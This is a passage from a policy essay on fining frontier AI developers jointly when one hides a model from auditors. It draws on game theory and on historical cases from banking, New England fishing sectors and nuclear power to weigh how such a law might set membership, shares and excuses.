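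Immunity works only if a member comes forward. A regulator could instead question every member about the others, which economists call cross-reporting. In *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, Rai and Sjöström (2004) studied this among village borrowers who know whether one another's projects have succeeded. The bank does not know, so under an ordinary loan it has to punish everyone who fails to repay, including the unlucky. If it asks borrowers about one another, it can be lenient with those whose neighbours confirm their bad luck and save its harshest penalties for those whose neighbours contradict them. Under joint liability without such reports, the bank makes less use of what the villagers know.

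The method works because the villagers are well informed. If B told the regulator that A had a hidden model and C denied knowing of one, both might be telling the truth. The regulator could not punish C for the disagreement without punishing ignorance. The regulator might still get leads by questioning all four peers separately and in confidence, and B would find it easier to answer a question that everyone had to answer than to volunteer an accusation. But without immunity, B would have no reason to answer honestly.

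The regulator would also have to decide whether B's report excuses C, D and E.

| Who is excused when B reports A | Cost to B of reporting | Cost to B of silence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.2bn | $120m | All stay silent |
| Only the first to report | Nothing | $120m, or $1.2bn if another peer reports first | A race to report |
| Every peer | Nothing | $120m, or nothing if another peer reports | Each waits for another to look |

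If only the first peer to report escapes the fine, each peer has reason to search, but all of them can expect to lose more than if none had searched. Suppose A is certainly hiding a model and any of its four peers can find it by spending $50m. If no one searches, each peer expects to lose $120m in fines. A peer that searches alone loses only the $50m. If all four search and each is equally likely to finish first, each expects to lose $950m, made up of the $50m search and a three-in-four chance of a $1.2bn fine. A peer that didn't search while the others did would lose the full $1.2bn, so each peer should search whatever the others do.

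All four therefore search, and the regulator learns about the model. But each would have lost only $120m on average if none had searched. The peers therefore have a strong reason not to search, and an understanding among four firms not to do so would be hard to tell from ordinary respect for confidentiality. If they did search, the regulator would collect $3.6bn from three firms that had each spent $50m trying to help it.

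### Waiting for someone else to look

Excusing every peer as soon as one reports is fairer, but it lets each of them leave the reporting to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) described this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. A group benefits if at least one member volunteers for a burdensome task, and a second volunteer adds nothing. Each member would rather volunteer than have nobody do so, but would most like someone else to volunteer.

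In the example, monitoring costs a peer $50m, and a report by any peer is worth $120m to each of them. If the peers cannot agree on who should monitor, each can only guess what the others will do. In Diekmann's solution, each monitors with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between monitoring and waiting. A peer is indifferent when the chance that none of the others is monitoring equals 50/120, or about 42%, because waiting then costs it an expected $50m. With n peers, the chance that nobody monitors is

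(50/120)^(n/(n − 1))

The last column of the table adds the regulator's own 10% chance of finding the model and assumes that monitoring always succeeds.

| Peers | Chance that each one monitors | Chance that nobody monitors | Chance that someone finds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 17% | 84% |
| 4 | 25% | 31% | 72% |
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 64% |

The chance of discovery is just above the 71% needed to deter A when there are four peers, but falls below it when there are twenty. Adding members makes each one so much less likely to look that the group's overall chance of discovery falls.

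*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the theory with real people. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann predicted, but groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased. The 40% figure for twenty peers may therefore be too pessimistic.

The estimate that monitoring is worth $120m is much too high, because it assumes B is sure that A has a hidden model and that a search will find it. If B thinks there is a one in five chance that A is hiding a model, even a perfect search saves it only $24m on average, which is less than the search's $50m cost. B would search only if it put the chance of finding a hidden model above 42%. Most of the time B would not be that suspicious, and a careful evader would try to avoid giving it reason to be.

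A regulator could avoid the waiting by assigning one member each year to monitor and making the others share the cost. It might choose a member that rents computers to A, whose records would make the search cheaper. The choice of monitor would matter a great deal, because the other three would then have no reason to watch.

### Trade secrets and a neutral inspector

Much of what B would need to examine at A is a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This includes training methods, data, computing records and plans for new models. An honest developer would object to the inspection as strongly as a dishonest one. If D had no hidden models but could lose $1bn by exposing its methods to rivals, it would still refuse to admit B's engineers, so B could not treat the refusal as evidence of hidden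 models.

B has its own reasons not to visit A. If B's next model resembled A's, A could accuse B of using what its engineers had seen, and B might spend years proving that it had found the method independently. Competition law would also discourage the visit, because B's engineers would learn A's plans.

Companies often deal with this problem by hiring an outsider to examine confidential material and reveal only a conclusion. The five developers could pay a neutral inspector to check each member's list of models and report only whether it was complete, so no rival would see A's secrets. A $50m inspection would cost each developer $10m, and a law requiring all five to contribute would prevent any of them from leaving the bill to the others.

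The inspector would need to read purchase records and computing logs, interview staff and arrive without notice. Developers might accept broader powers by contract than a legislature would grant, especially if every competitor accepted them too. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it. But this kind of inspection is an audit, which the American bill would already require without fining other developers for one developer's failure.

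Paying the inspector jointly would also bring back the incentive to stay silent. Suppose the inspector finds A's hidden model and the law still fines every member. The peers would lose $1.2bn each if the inspector told the regulator, so they would want it to tell only them. The outcome might be acceptable if they could persuade A to declare the model, but otherwise they would prefer the inspector to stay silent, and an inspector hoping for another contract would know that. To prevent this, the law would have to make the inspector report directly to the regulator and excuse the peers from the fine whenever it did so. The group fine would then serve mainly to make developers pay for inspections, which an ordinary levy could do.

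The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a joint standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would be patterned on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramakrishnan argues instead for regulation in which government institutions or credibly neutral experts ensure that developers investigate their risks. California may move in that direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state's proposals in November included independent monitors for AI labs.

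A neutral inspector could still miss something a peer knows. The most useful example is a peer that rents computers to A and notices five months of unexplained training. A legislature could get that information more simply by requiring every cloud provider to report large training runs, whether or not it develops models.

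## Industries whose members have answered for one another

The lending trials tested joint liability on small loans over a few years, but three American industries have operated under it for much longer, with whole businesses at stake. In the nineteenth century, banks in several states guaranteed one another's debts. Fishing boats in New England now share the penalties when their group catches too much or misreports its catch, and nuclear power companies must all help pay for a serious accident at any of their reactors. In each group, a member could hide something that would later cost the others money, though none of the groups was liable for a member's failure to answer a summons.

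### Banks that guaranteed one another's debts

Before the Civil War, American banks issued their own paper money, and anyone holding a failed bank's notes could lose most of their value. In 1829 New York became the first state to make banks pay for one another's failures. Joshua Forman, the Syracuse businessman who devised the plan, took the idea from Canton, China, where merchants licensed to trade with foreigners were liable for one another's debts. He reasoned that New York's banks shared an exclusive right to issue paper money, so they should share responsibility for it (FDIC 2024). AI developers have no such privilege today, so Forman's argument would apply to them only if the law required a licence that few firms could get.

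New York's banks each paid 0.5% of their capital a year into a common Safety Fund until they had paid 3%. If failures drained the fund, payments resumed at no more than 0.5% a year. A bank therefore had little to lose from its neighbours' recklessness. Three state commissioners examined about 90 member banks at the system's peak. They could ask a court to stop a bank only if it was insolvent or had broken the law. The banks chose two of the commissioners until 1837, when the governor began appointing all three.

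Eleven members failed in the three years to 1842. Clement, in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the four failures of 1841 produced claims of more than $1.7m, when the fund had only $572,000. The state borrowed nearly $1m to cover the shortfall and finished paying creditors in 1847. People who could not wait that long often sold their notes for 30–50% below face value.

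Indiana chose a different arrangement in 1834. Its State Bank was a federation of ten, later thirteen, independent banks called branches. Each had its own shareholders and kept its own profits, but if a branch failed and could not pay its debts within a year, the others had to pay them. *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States* (Golembe and Warburton, 1958) describes a supervisory board with far more power than New York's commissioners. Every branch had a director on the board, and the legislature appointed four more. The board received monthly accounts and inspected each branch at least twice a year. By a two-thirds vote it could close a branch that was insolvent, had broken the law, had disobeyed an order or was run badly enough to endanger the others, and the branch could not appeal to a court.

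The inspectors looked for concealment as well as bad loans. A former cashier recalled that the bank's first president, Samuel Merrill, never gave notice of his visits. In 1840 Merrill sent an examiner to three branches with 21 questions, including whether any director was borrowing under other people's names to make his own debts look smaller. An AI inspector might similarly ask whether A had trained a model through another company.

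The board used its powers at least twice. In 1838 it objected to large loans that the cashier and several directors of the Lafayette branch had taken from their own bank. The branch's directors refused to condemn the loans, so the board threatened to suspend the branch, and the cashier resigned. In 1843 the board closed the Lawrenceburgh branch after years of complaints about favours to directors and shareholders. The other branches kept accepting Lawrenceburgh's notes, and the branch reopened a few months later. The guarantee made closure a more credible threat, because the board could discipline a branch without ruining the people who held its notes.

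No Indiana branch failed in about thirty years, which included the national panics of 1837 and 1857. Ohio adopted a similar system in 1845, and four of its about 34 branches failed. The other branches redeemed all the failed branches' notes. Iowa had no failures, but its system lasted only from 1858 to 1865, a period of easier economic conditions.

Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, argues that such schemes controlled risk when members had a strong incentive to restrain one another and the power to do it. Weber calculated, as Clement reports, that the failure of an average branch would have cost each of the others about 20% of its capital in Indiana but only about 5% in Ohio. Ohio's guarantee covered notes but not deposits, and it spread losses over more banks.

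The difference between the two states could be due to chance. If each of Indiana's thirteen branches had independently run the same risk of failure as Ohio's, about 12%, there would still have been a one in five chance that none failed. The FDIC also notes that both states gave money to struggling branches, some of which might otherwise have failed. No such rescue is possible in an audit, because one developer cannot produce another's model.

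Banking historians also disagree about the wider record. Calomiris, in *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* (1990), concluded that insurance systems succeeded when banks regulated themselves and mutual liability made that regulation credible. Hartley doubts that the guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa succeeded. Clement reports that, outside Indiana, insured banks failed about as often as comparable uninsured state-chartered banks, or somewhat more often. Indiana's branches did much better than the "free banks" outside the state's guarantee, 68 of which suspended operations between 1854 and 1863. But many free banks were reckless or fraudulent from the start, so they make a poor comparison.

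Indiana's branches also had little reason to harm one another because they were all in different towns, and a merchant in one town was unlikely to borrow in the next. Merrill's examiner had to ride 80 miles from Fort Wayne to South Bend and another 37 to Michigan City. A branch that voted to close another would gain few customers, and it could show its accounts to the other branches' directors without revealing much they could use to compete with it. By contrast, if the members of an AI group voted to expel one developer, they could take its business immediately.

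From 1852 the branches competed with free banks and survived. The free banks had no seat on the board and did not share the guarantee, so Indiana's experience shows that jointly liable firms can withstand competition from outsiders, but not whether they would supervise one another fairly if they competed among themselves.

### Fishing boats that share a catch limit

Groundfish are species such as cod, haddock and flounder that live near the seabed. In New England, a boat with a groundfish permit can fish under general rules or join a sector, a group that receives a yearly allowance for each stock of fish. eCFR's *Sector allocation*, the federal rule in force in July 2026, makes a sector's members jointly and severally liable for exceeding the allowance, throwing back fish of legal size, and misreporting the catch. The regulator may fine a boat's owner or suspend the boat's permit for one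 of these violations by another boat in the sector. Cooperatives that catch pollock off Alaska have a similar rule, also in eCFR.

A fishing sector that exceeds its catch allowance has the excess deducted from its allowance the following year. Members cannot escape this by dissolving the sector. If ten boats catch 10,000 pounds too much cod and then join other sectors, each brings 1,000 pounds less of cod allowance to its new sector. A similar rule could make AI developers pay their share of a fine even if they left the liability group just before it was imposed.

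These boats compete for the same fish and the same buyers. When one boat overfishes, the others in its sector may have to stop early, but only if the catch is recorded. A hidden catch isn't deducted from the group's allowance that year, and a member that reports it could bring a penalty on everyone. Developer B has the same reason to stay silent if it learns that developer A has hidden a model.

The rule relies partly on outsiders to overcome that silence. Each sector must have a monitoring plan and name the independent companies that will put observers or cameras on its boats. Boats report their catch on each trip, and the sector reports any enforcement problems to the regulator every week. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose fisheries service regulates the boats, can also check what fish dealers say they bought.

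Every sector must also set out how it will discipline or remove members that break its rules, and an expelled boat cannot fish for groundfish anywhere else for the rest of the fishing year. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a market ban that its competitors could impose.

Sector members can agree by contract who ultimately pays a penalty. In a clause in Law Insider's *Joint Liability and Indemnification*, each member acknowledges that the regulator may charge members jointly. If an offender has signed an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone else's loss, and has enough money, it ends up paying the innocent members' penalties as well as its own.

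An indemnity could make an AI developer lose more by refusing an audit than the fine cap allows. Suppose A had promised to reimburse its peers for any group fine that it caused. If it then refused to produce its model, it would pay its own $1.2bn fine and owe the others $4.8bn. The $6bn total would be twice its gain from refusing. A would not sign this promise if it already had a model to hide, so the law would have to make signing a condition of membership. A could then argue in court that the legislature was using a private contract to get around its own cap on fines.

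### How Carlos Rafael deceived the regulator

Joint liability did not prevent the best-known groundfish fraud. Carlos Rafael, a businessman in New Bedford, Massachusetts, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to falsifying catch records. His boats belonged to Sector IX, one of 19 sectors in the region. They had caught more of several important stocks than the sector reported. Federal agents had uncovered the fraud by posing as prospective buyers of his business.

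Rafael was unusually well placed to deceive everyone else. He had been president of the sector, his boats dominated it, and WBUR's *Fishing Group Led By New Bedford's 'Codfather' Is Shut Down* (2017) reports that his daughter was among its officials. He also controlled a fish dealer, Carlos Seafood, so when his boats sold to it, he was responsible for the records of both the catch and the sale. Medieval justices could compare reports from several courts because different people had made them, but NOAA lost much of that advantage when Rafael controlled both businesses.

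The regulator, NOAA, was slow to punish the group. According to a statement by the New England Fisheries Management Council (2017), which helps set the rules, NOAA provisionally approved Sector IX's plan in April, the month after Rafael's plea. In September the council asked for immediate enforcement. NOAA withdrew its approval on 20 November because, according to its *Disapproval of Northeast Fishery Sector IX Operational Plan*, the sector and its participants were not complying with the plan. SeafoodSource's *New England Sector IX responds to NOAA move* describes a letter to the sector that identified its failure to account for Rafael's excess catch as one of the biggest problems. Sector IX's representatives opposed the decision.

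The shutdown affected 60 permit holders, 22 active boats and 85 fishermen, according to The Maritime Executive's *NOAA Shuts Down 22 Fishing Boats over "Codfather" Scandal*. Many of the boats were Rafael's, but the sanction also covered people who had not pleaded guilty to anything. The sector still had to give up 72,224 pounds of witch flounder in 2018, according to the Maine Coast Fishermen's Association's *The Saga of the Codfather Continues* (2018). The association also accused an industry group and others of moving permits around to avoid the restrictions.

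Penalties on Rafael himself finally removed him from the industry. NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael* describes a 2019 agreement under which he paid about $3m, gave up his dealer's permit, and had to stop fishing and sell his boats. Seventeen of his former captains also accepted sanctions.

The case is better evidence about how to design a group than about whether honest rivals would report an offender. A sector must contain at least three permit holders with no business ties to one another, but beyond those three, one person can own any number of the boats. In a group of five similar AI developers, A would have only one vote in five. It could still dominate a group of small developers that rented its computers or used its models, and a rule against common ownership would not cover that kind of dependence.

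Most of the other 18 sectors were not in the news, but that does not show that joint liability worked among their boats. A sector with no known fraud may be honest or may have hidden its misreporting well. Researchers could find out only by comparing reported catches with observer and camera records, in sectors with and without a dominant owner.

### Nuclear operators and peer review

American nuclear companies share the cost of accidents and also inspect one another's plants, though the shared cost may not have led to the inspections. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator must buy ordinary liability insurance, now $500m for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes a further payment, called a retrospective premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last adjusted the maximum premium in 2023, to about $158m per reactor for each accident, with no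 more than about $25m due in any year. With roughly 95 reactors in operation, the premiums for one accident could total up to about $15bn.

A company with eight reactors could owe almost $1.3bn for an accident at another company's plant. That is slightly more than B would pay under a full group fine, although the company could spread its payments over about seven years. The money would compensate victims, and every operator would owe the same amount per reactor, however careful it was. No accident has triggered the retrospective premiums. Claims from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stayed within the operator's ordinary insurance.

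After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to every plant, usually about every two years. They watch the operators at work and give the plant a confidential rating. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how it used embarrassment instead. Chief executives met each year and learned how their plants compared, in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to them.

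Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. The company made large changes only after the NRC closed the plant. The threat of closure by the NRC gave INPO's advice much of its force.

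Shared liability probably mattered less than the regulator did. Retrospective premiums began in the 1970s, with a maximum of only $5m per reactor, but the companies did not create a national system of peer review until after Three Mile Island. They founded INPO within a year of the accident, when the maximum was still $5m. Congress raised it to $63m in 1988.

In 1979, the companies feared that another accident would turn the public and the government against all of them. Germany's government reacted this way after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, permanently closing eight of the country's seventeen reactors. The reactors' owners had no connection with Fukushima and owed nothing for it, but they lost far more than a retrospective premium would have cost them.

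AI developers might face similar consequences after a disaster, but one developer's refusal to answer a summons is less likely to damage the others. If developer A refused, developer B could tell customers that it had produced its own models for audit on time, and might win some of A's business. Shared reputation would give B a reason to press A to comply only if the public or the legislature blamed the whole industry for the refusal.

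The nuclear companies also had less to lose by cooperating than AI developers would. When INPO began, most of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so they could share how they trained their operators without losing customers to one another. Peer review continued after several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which suggests that it can survive some rivalry. But a power plant doesn't attract customers through its safety procedures, whereas a developer's training methods may be its main advantage over its rivals.

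Peer review also did not stop an operator from misleading the regulator. In 2001 the NRC wanted the operators of reactors like Davis-Besse in Ohio to inspect them for cracks by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator gave the NRC misleading information and obtained an extension until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's visits had not exposed the damage, even though its teams could enter the plant. The company later paid $28m to settle a criminal case over its statements. Davis-Besse is the closest nuclear parallel to developer A asking for more time to prepare access to a model it does not want anyone to see.

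Recent proposals for AI insurance draw on the nuclear industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than insurance causes by encouraging carelessness. He recommends requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, with the requirement designed to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. An insurer with no competitors would not have to relax its standards to keep a customer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he states that it did not fund the research.

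Trout's argument is stronger for accidents than for evasion. He finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers, because the market does little to discourage them. His insurance, like the compulsory insurance Weil favours, would help with audits only if A had to admit inspectors to keep its cover. But a mutual owned by five competitors would give B, C, D and E some control over whether A could operate, so its managers would need to be independent of them.

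### Which conditions went with success

| Group | What members answered for | Were members direct rivals? | What they could inspect | What they could do to an offender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana banks, 13 and later 20 | All of a failed member's debts | Hardly, since they were in separate towns | Monthly accounts and surprise visits | Close it by a two-thirds vote | No failures |
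| Ohio banks, about 34 | A failed member's notes | Less clear | Regular accounts and yearly visits | Close it or restrict its business | Four failures, with all notes redeemed |
| New York banks, up to about 90 | Debts, through a limited fund | Some were | Little, since commissioners did the examining | Almost nothing | Eleven failures in three years, and the state had to borrow |
| Fishing Sector IX | Excess catch, discards and misreporting | Yes, though one owner dominated | Catch reports and monitors' records | Expel it for the fishing year | Years of undetected fraud, then a shutdown |
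| Nuclear operators, about 95 reactors | Accident costs above $500m | Mostly not at first | Plants, through INPO's teams | Embarrass it, with the NRC able to close it | No call on the shared layer, but one serious deception |

The groups with the best records, Indiana's banks and the nuclear operators, had inspectors with real access and an authority that could close an offender. Members of each group also competed little with one another. New York's banks had neither the power to restrain a reckless member nor much money at stake if it failed. Sector IX had competing members, outside monitors and the power to expel, but the offender ran the group that was supposed to control him.

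If the law only fined the group, developers B to E would have more at stake than New York's banks did, but none of the access or authority that Indiana's banks had. They would also have stronger reasons to harm one another. A law could supply the missing powers by giving an independent board full access to every member's records and the right to suspend a developer. But that board could act against A without fining anyone else. The bank and nuclear cases give little evidence on whether the fine would add anything, because nobody ran the same inspection system without shared liability.

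Indiana's system differed from New York's in size, inspections, the amount at risk and the distance between members, and the state also owned half of the original stock. Any of these might explain Indiana's better record, and three industries are too few to show which does. The cases are also a skewed sample, because people write histories of arrangements that worked unusually well or failed spectacularly. Adding the merchants of Canton, whose mutual liability gave Forman his idea, would make the record look worse. When the Treaty of Nanking ended their monopoly in 1842, insolvent members still owed British creditors a great deal of money, and the treaty required the Chinese government to pay $3m to settle the debts.

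## Who belongs, who pays, who is excused, and what the law allows

A legislature that wanted to fine AI developers as a group would have to decide who belongs to the group, how members split the fine, and which members to excuse. Nobody appears to have drafted such a law for audits. The closest proposal is Friedman's plan for AI catastrophes, which takes American insurers as its model.

### Friedman's shared residual liability

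When an American insurer becomes insolvent, state guaranty associations collect money from the surviving insurers to pay its policyholders. In October 2025 Friedman proposed a similar rule for frontier AI firms. If one causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. He notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125bn of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16tn. An AI system might cause damage on that scale, and no developer could pay the larger sum.

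Suppose developer A's model causes $100bn of damage and A can pay only $60bn. Its peers owe the other $40bn, divided in proportion to their own riskiness. If Friedman's formula assigned B half of the peers' total risk, C a quarter, D 15% and E 10%, they would owe $20bn, $10bn, $6bn and $4bn. Each could reduce its share of any future bill by becoming safer.

The peers would normally pay only after A had exhausted its own funds. Friedman doubts that waiting that long is always wise, because it could bankrupt a firm close to an important safety discovery or let a less careful owner buy its technology. He suggests other triggers for the peers' payment: a fixed sum, a percentage of the most the responsible firm could pay, or a decision by a public authority. The law could also keep exhaustion as the general rule and allow exceptions. Letting an authority decide would be the most flexible option,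 but the largest developers would lobby hardest for early help.

One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay for them. Friedman replies that exhaustion works like an insurance deductible, since A loses everything it has before its peers pay anything. With an earlier trigger, the law could treat the peers' payments as loans to A, or exclude A from government grants and legal safe harbours. He adds that moral hazard already exists, because the public pays when a firm cannot cover the damage from a catastrophe. His rule would make other AI firms pay instead, and they would have more reason than the public to restrain A and be better placed to do it.

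This rule suits catastrophes, because somebody has to bear the loss and it is fairer to place it on an industry that profits from AI than on the victims. But Friedman concedes that the rule would have little effect if courts seldom held the responsible firm liable. A developer that hides its models from auditors is less likely to be held liable, so his plan depends on working audits.

### When the trigger is a failure to produce a model

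A can easily pay its own fine, so if it refused to produce a model, exhaustion would never trigger its peers' liability. The $3bn residual penalty, under which each peer owes $450m, is closer to Friedman's fixed-sum trigger, but several of the facts that justify his rule don't hold here.

| | Catastrophe | Failure to produce a model |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the total | The victims' losses | A figure in the statute |
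| The responsible firm's finances | Exhausted | Usually sound |
| Who receives the money | The victims | The treasury |
| Whether the firm can still put things right | Rarely | Yes, by producing the model |

The reply on moral hazard is also much weaker. A would pay 3% of one year's turnover and keep its $3bn gain, so the deductible is far too small to deter A. Friedman's other point, that the peers would restrain A, depends on information and leverage that developers mostly lack.

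A failure to produce a model causes one measurable loss, which is the regulator's cost of investigating by other means. Suppose the regulator spends $100m interviewing former employees and studying cloud records. The five developers could advance $20m each and reclaim the money from A. That would follow Friedman's logic closely, but a $100m bill would not persuade A to produce the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer failed to produce these records in a lawsuit over harm, the court could infer that they would have counted against it. This would deter only a developer that expects to be sued. The inference would not affect A if its hidden model never hurt anyone.

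### Who has to belong

A legislature might let each developer choose between joining the group and lodging a $2bn deposit. That choice would help A evade an audit. A would gain $3bn by refusing to produce its model. It would lose $3.2bn if it had lodged the deposit but only $1.2bn if it had joined the group, so a developer planning to refuse would join.

Careful developers might leave for the opposite reason. If capital costs 8% a year, holding a $2bn deposit costs $160m a year. A member whose four peers each have a 5% yearly chance of failing to produce a model expects to pay $90m a year for them, at $450m for each failure. If it raises its estimate for A to 21%, the expected cost rises to $162m and the deposit becomes cheaper. Compulsory membership is therefore the better option for any group fine, although it prevents careful developers from leaving members they distrust.

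About five members is a sensible size for a group. In a group of twenty, the same $1.8bn would be only $95m for each peer, and each would have more reason to wait for somebody else to act. Each member's expected cost would stay at $90m a year, because the group would have more failures but each would cost a member less. If the law instead charged every member $1.2bn for each failure, that expected cost would rise from $240m a year in a group of five to $1.14bn in a group of twenty. The drawback of a small group is that a single failure costs each member a lot.

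The law also needs a definition of membership that developers cannot easily avoid. Friedman would include all frontier firms, but he warns elsewhere that a rule based on a model's size can miss smaller models that become dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers anyone who directs a training run above 10²⁶ operations or controls a model with specified dangerous capabilities. A capability test is harder to avoid than a computing threshold, but developers would dispute its results. The bill also includes companies under common day-to-day management but leaves out passive investors. An audit law could treat such a corporate family as one member, so that A could not put its hidden model into a shell company.

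Very small developers should stay outside the group, because one with $2bn of turnover could harm its larger rivals by defaulting on purpose. They would still owe individual fines. The drawback is that no peer would answer for a small developer with a dangerous model.

The same model bill would make distributors and deployers jointly liable with developers for harm they helped to cause. A deployer is a person or company that uses a model or makes it available to others. Joint liability makes sense for an accident, because a hospital that installs a model badly may be partly responsible for an injury. But the hospital cannot hand over A's weights, and fining it for A's refusal would punish a customer with almost no influence over A, so deployers should be liable only for the systems they control.

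Computing suppliers could help more, and requiring them to report large training runs and obey suspension orders would secure most of that help. Making them members of the group as well would encourage them to watch A more closely, but they might refuse to serve any developer that looked risky. Separate duties are the better choice, although suppliers might then miss things that the required reports don't cover.

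Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download, so an inspector may already have the model. The regulator might still need unpublished versions, training records or the original safety tests. If a loose collective publishes a model and dissolves, no peer can make it produce them. A better rule would require a solvent sponsor or hosting platform to keep the records before it distributed a very capable model. Some open projects would find no sponsor, and others would publish through platforms abroad.

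Foreign developers may have plenty of money but keep it abroad. The EU's AI Act already requires many of them to appoint a representative in the EU, and a regulator could also demand a deposit before they start selling there. Without a deposit, domestic developers in the group would be guaranteeing a rival that could leave the market. However, requiring one would deter some foreign developers from entering.

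### Who pays first, and who gets the money back

Dividing the fine among members punishes the evader too lightly, while fining every member in full lets a small member do enormous damage to its rivals. The best form is residual liability, with a total penalty above the evader's cap and a rule that no peer pays more than the evader. Its weakness is that the legislature must still guess the evader's gain in advance.

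Under Friedman's risk formula, with the shares from the catastrophe example, B would owe $900m of the peers' $1.8bn, C $450m, D $270m and E $180m. But B might use a great deal of computing power and know nothing about A. A legislature could charge more to members that know more about A, such as one that rents it computers, but those members would then have a reason to stop dealing with A, and would know less about what it was doing if they did. Shares based on turnover are cruder but avoid that problem.

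Peers who pay for another member's failure will want to recover their money. In 1907, Oklahoma gave its bank guaranty fund a lien, a legal claim on particular property, over a failed bank's assets for whatever the fund had paid to depositors, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Noble State Bank v. Haskell* (1911) describes. An AI law could similarly let B, C, D and E recover their payments from A.

Letting the peers recover their payments from A would be fair to them, but it would also reduce their reason to act. If A repaid each peer's $450m over three years in equal instalments without interest, the delay would cost each peer only about $63m at an 8% discount rate. A's total loss of $3bn would be only about $2.75bn in today's money, so refusing would still be profitable. With interest, A would lose the full $3bn in today's money. A would then effectively be paying a fine of 7.5% of its turnover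 through its competitors, which the legislature could have imposed on A directly by raising the cap.

Recovery rules need careful wording. The Future of Life Institute's bill would cancel any contract that makes a company in a model's supply chain cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. The clause is meant to stop large developers from passing their liability to weaker customers. If a legislature copied it into an audit law, it could also cancel a promise by A to reimburse B.

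### Insuring the members through a mutual

The mutual insurer that Friedman expects developers to form could offer basic cover to firms that meet minimum safety standards and further layers of cover to firms that exceed them. Trout adds that a mutual's owners have a direct reason to prevent losses, because they keep the savings. He would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one firm they cover and would leave A inspecting itself.

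Insurance could still work against an audit. Trout points out that a liability insurer can reduce its costs by preventing harm or by helping clients avoid blame for it. He cites research finding that cyber insurers had hired lawyers who buried damaging information. A mutual that would have to pay for an AI catastrophe might prefer that A's worst test results never reach an auditor.

A statute should therefore make production of the model a condition of cover and bar the mutual from paying the evader's own fine. If the mutual paid the peers' $1.8bn and recovered it equally from all five members, each would owe $360m. Each peer's stake would fall by a fifth, and A would pay $360m on top of its own fine. The reduced pressure on the peers would be tolerable if the mutual's inspectors were good, but enforcement would then depend mostly on those inspectors.

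### Four excuses and what they leave

The law would need to excuse some failures to produce and some peers of a real evader. A first draft might read:

1. A peer owes nothing if it gave the regulator specific and truthful information about a hidden model before the regulator found it.
2. A peer owes nothing if it paid its share of a joint inspection, answered the regulator's questions fully and, when the regulator asked, used any lawful contractual right that could make the evader comply.
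3. Nobody owes a fine while a binding order from a developer's home government forbids access. The developer must disclose the order within two days, must not have asked for it, and must apply for permission and give whatever access the order allows.
4. Nobody owes a fine for a technical failure outside the developer's control, if the developer reports it within a day, preserves the evidence and gives access within 30 days.

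Every peer that reports a hidden model before the regulator finds it should be excused, not only the first to report. Otherwise members would race to report first, as they do under cartel leniency. This excuse cannot help peers when a member openly refuses to produce its model, because the regulator already knows about the refusal.

The rules have to excuse a developer whose own government forbids access to the model, since no fine can make it lawful to disobey that order. A might still lobby quietly for such an order, and September's missed British tests showed how hard it is for outsiders to learn who blocked access. The regulator should therefore still be able to restrict the model until somebody has inspected it. That would remove much of A's reason to seek an order, but it would also hurt a developer that had honestly tried to comply.

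If a third party held a sealed copy of the model, a technical failure would rarely be a genuine reason for not producing it. The copy would also give thieves another place to steal the model from. A 30-day limit for repairs is a compromise, because complex systems can take longer to fix and a developer can alter a lot in a month.

The excuse for reasonable steps could make the rule ineffective. If B can be certain of escaping liability by paying $10m towards a joint inspection, it will never spend more than that to change A's mind. B has more reason to act if it cannot predict the regulator's decision. The table shows the four peers' combined expected loss when A openly refuses, excluding what they spend on the steps.

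| Chance that the regulator accepts each peer's excuse | Residual penalty, $450m each | Full fine, $1.2bn each |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8bn | $4.8bn |
| 50% | $0.9bn | $2.4bn |
| 80% | $0.36bn | $0.96bn |
| Certain | nothing | nothing |

A will comply only if refusing costs it another $1.8bn. Under the residual penalty, if the peers have any real chance of being excused, they have too little at stake to pay A that much. Under the full fine, the regulator would have to reject the excuses of at least three in eight honest peers, which is undesirable in a legal system.

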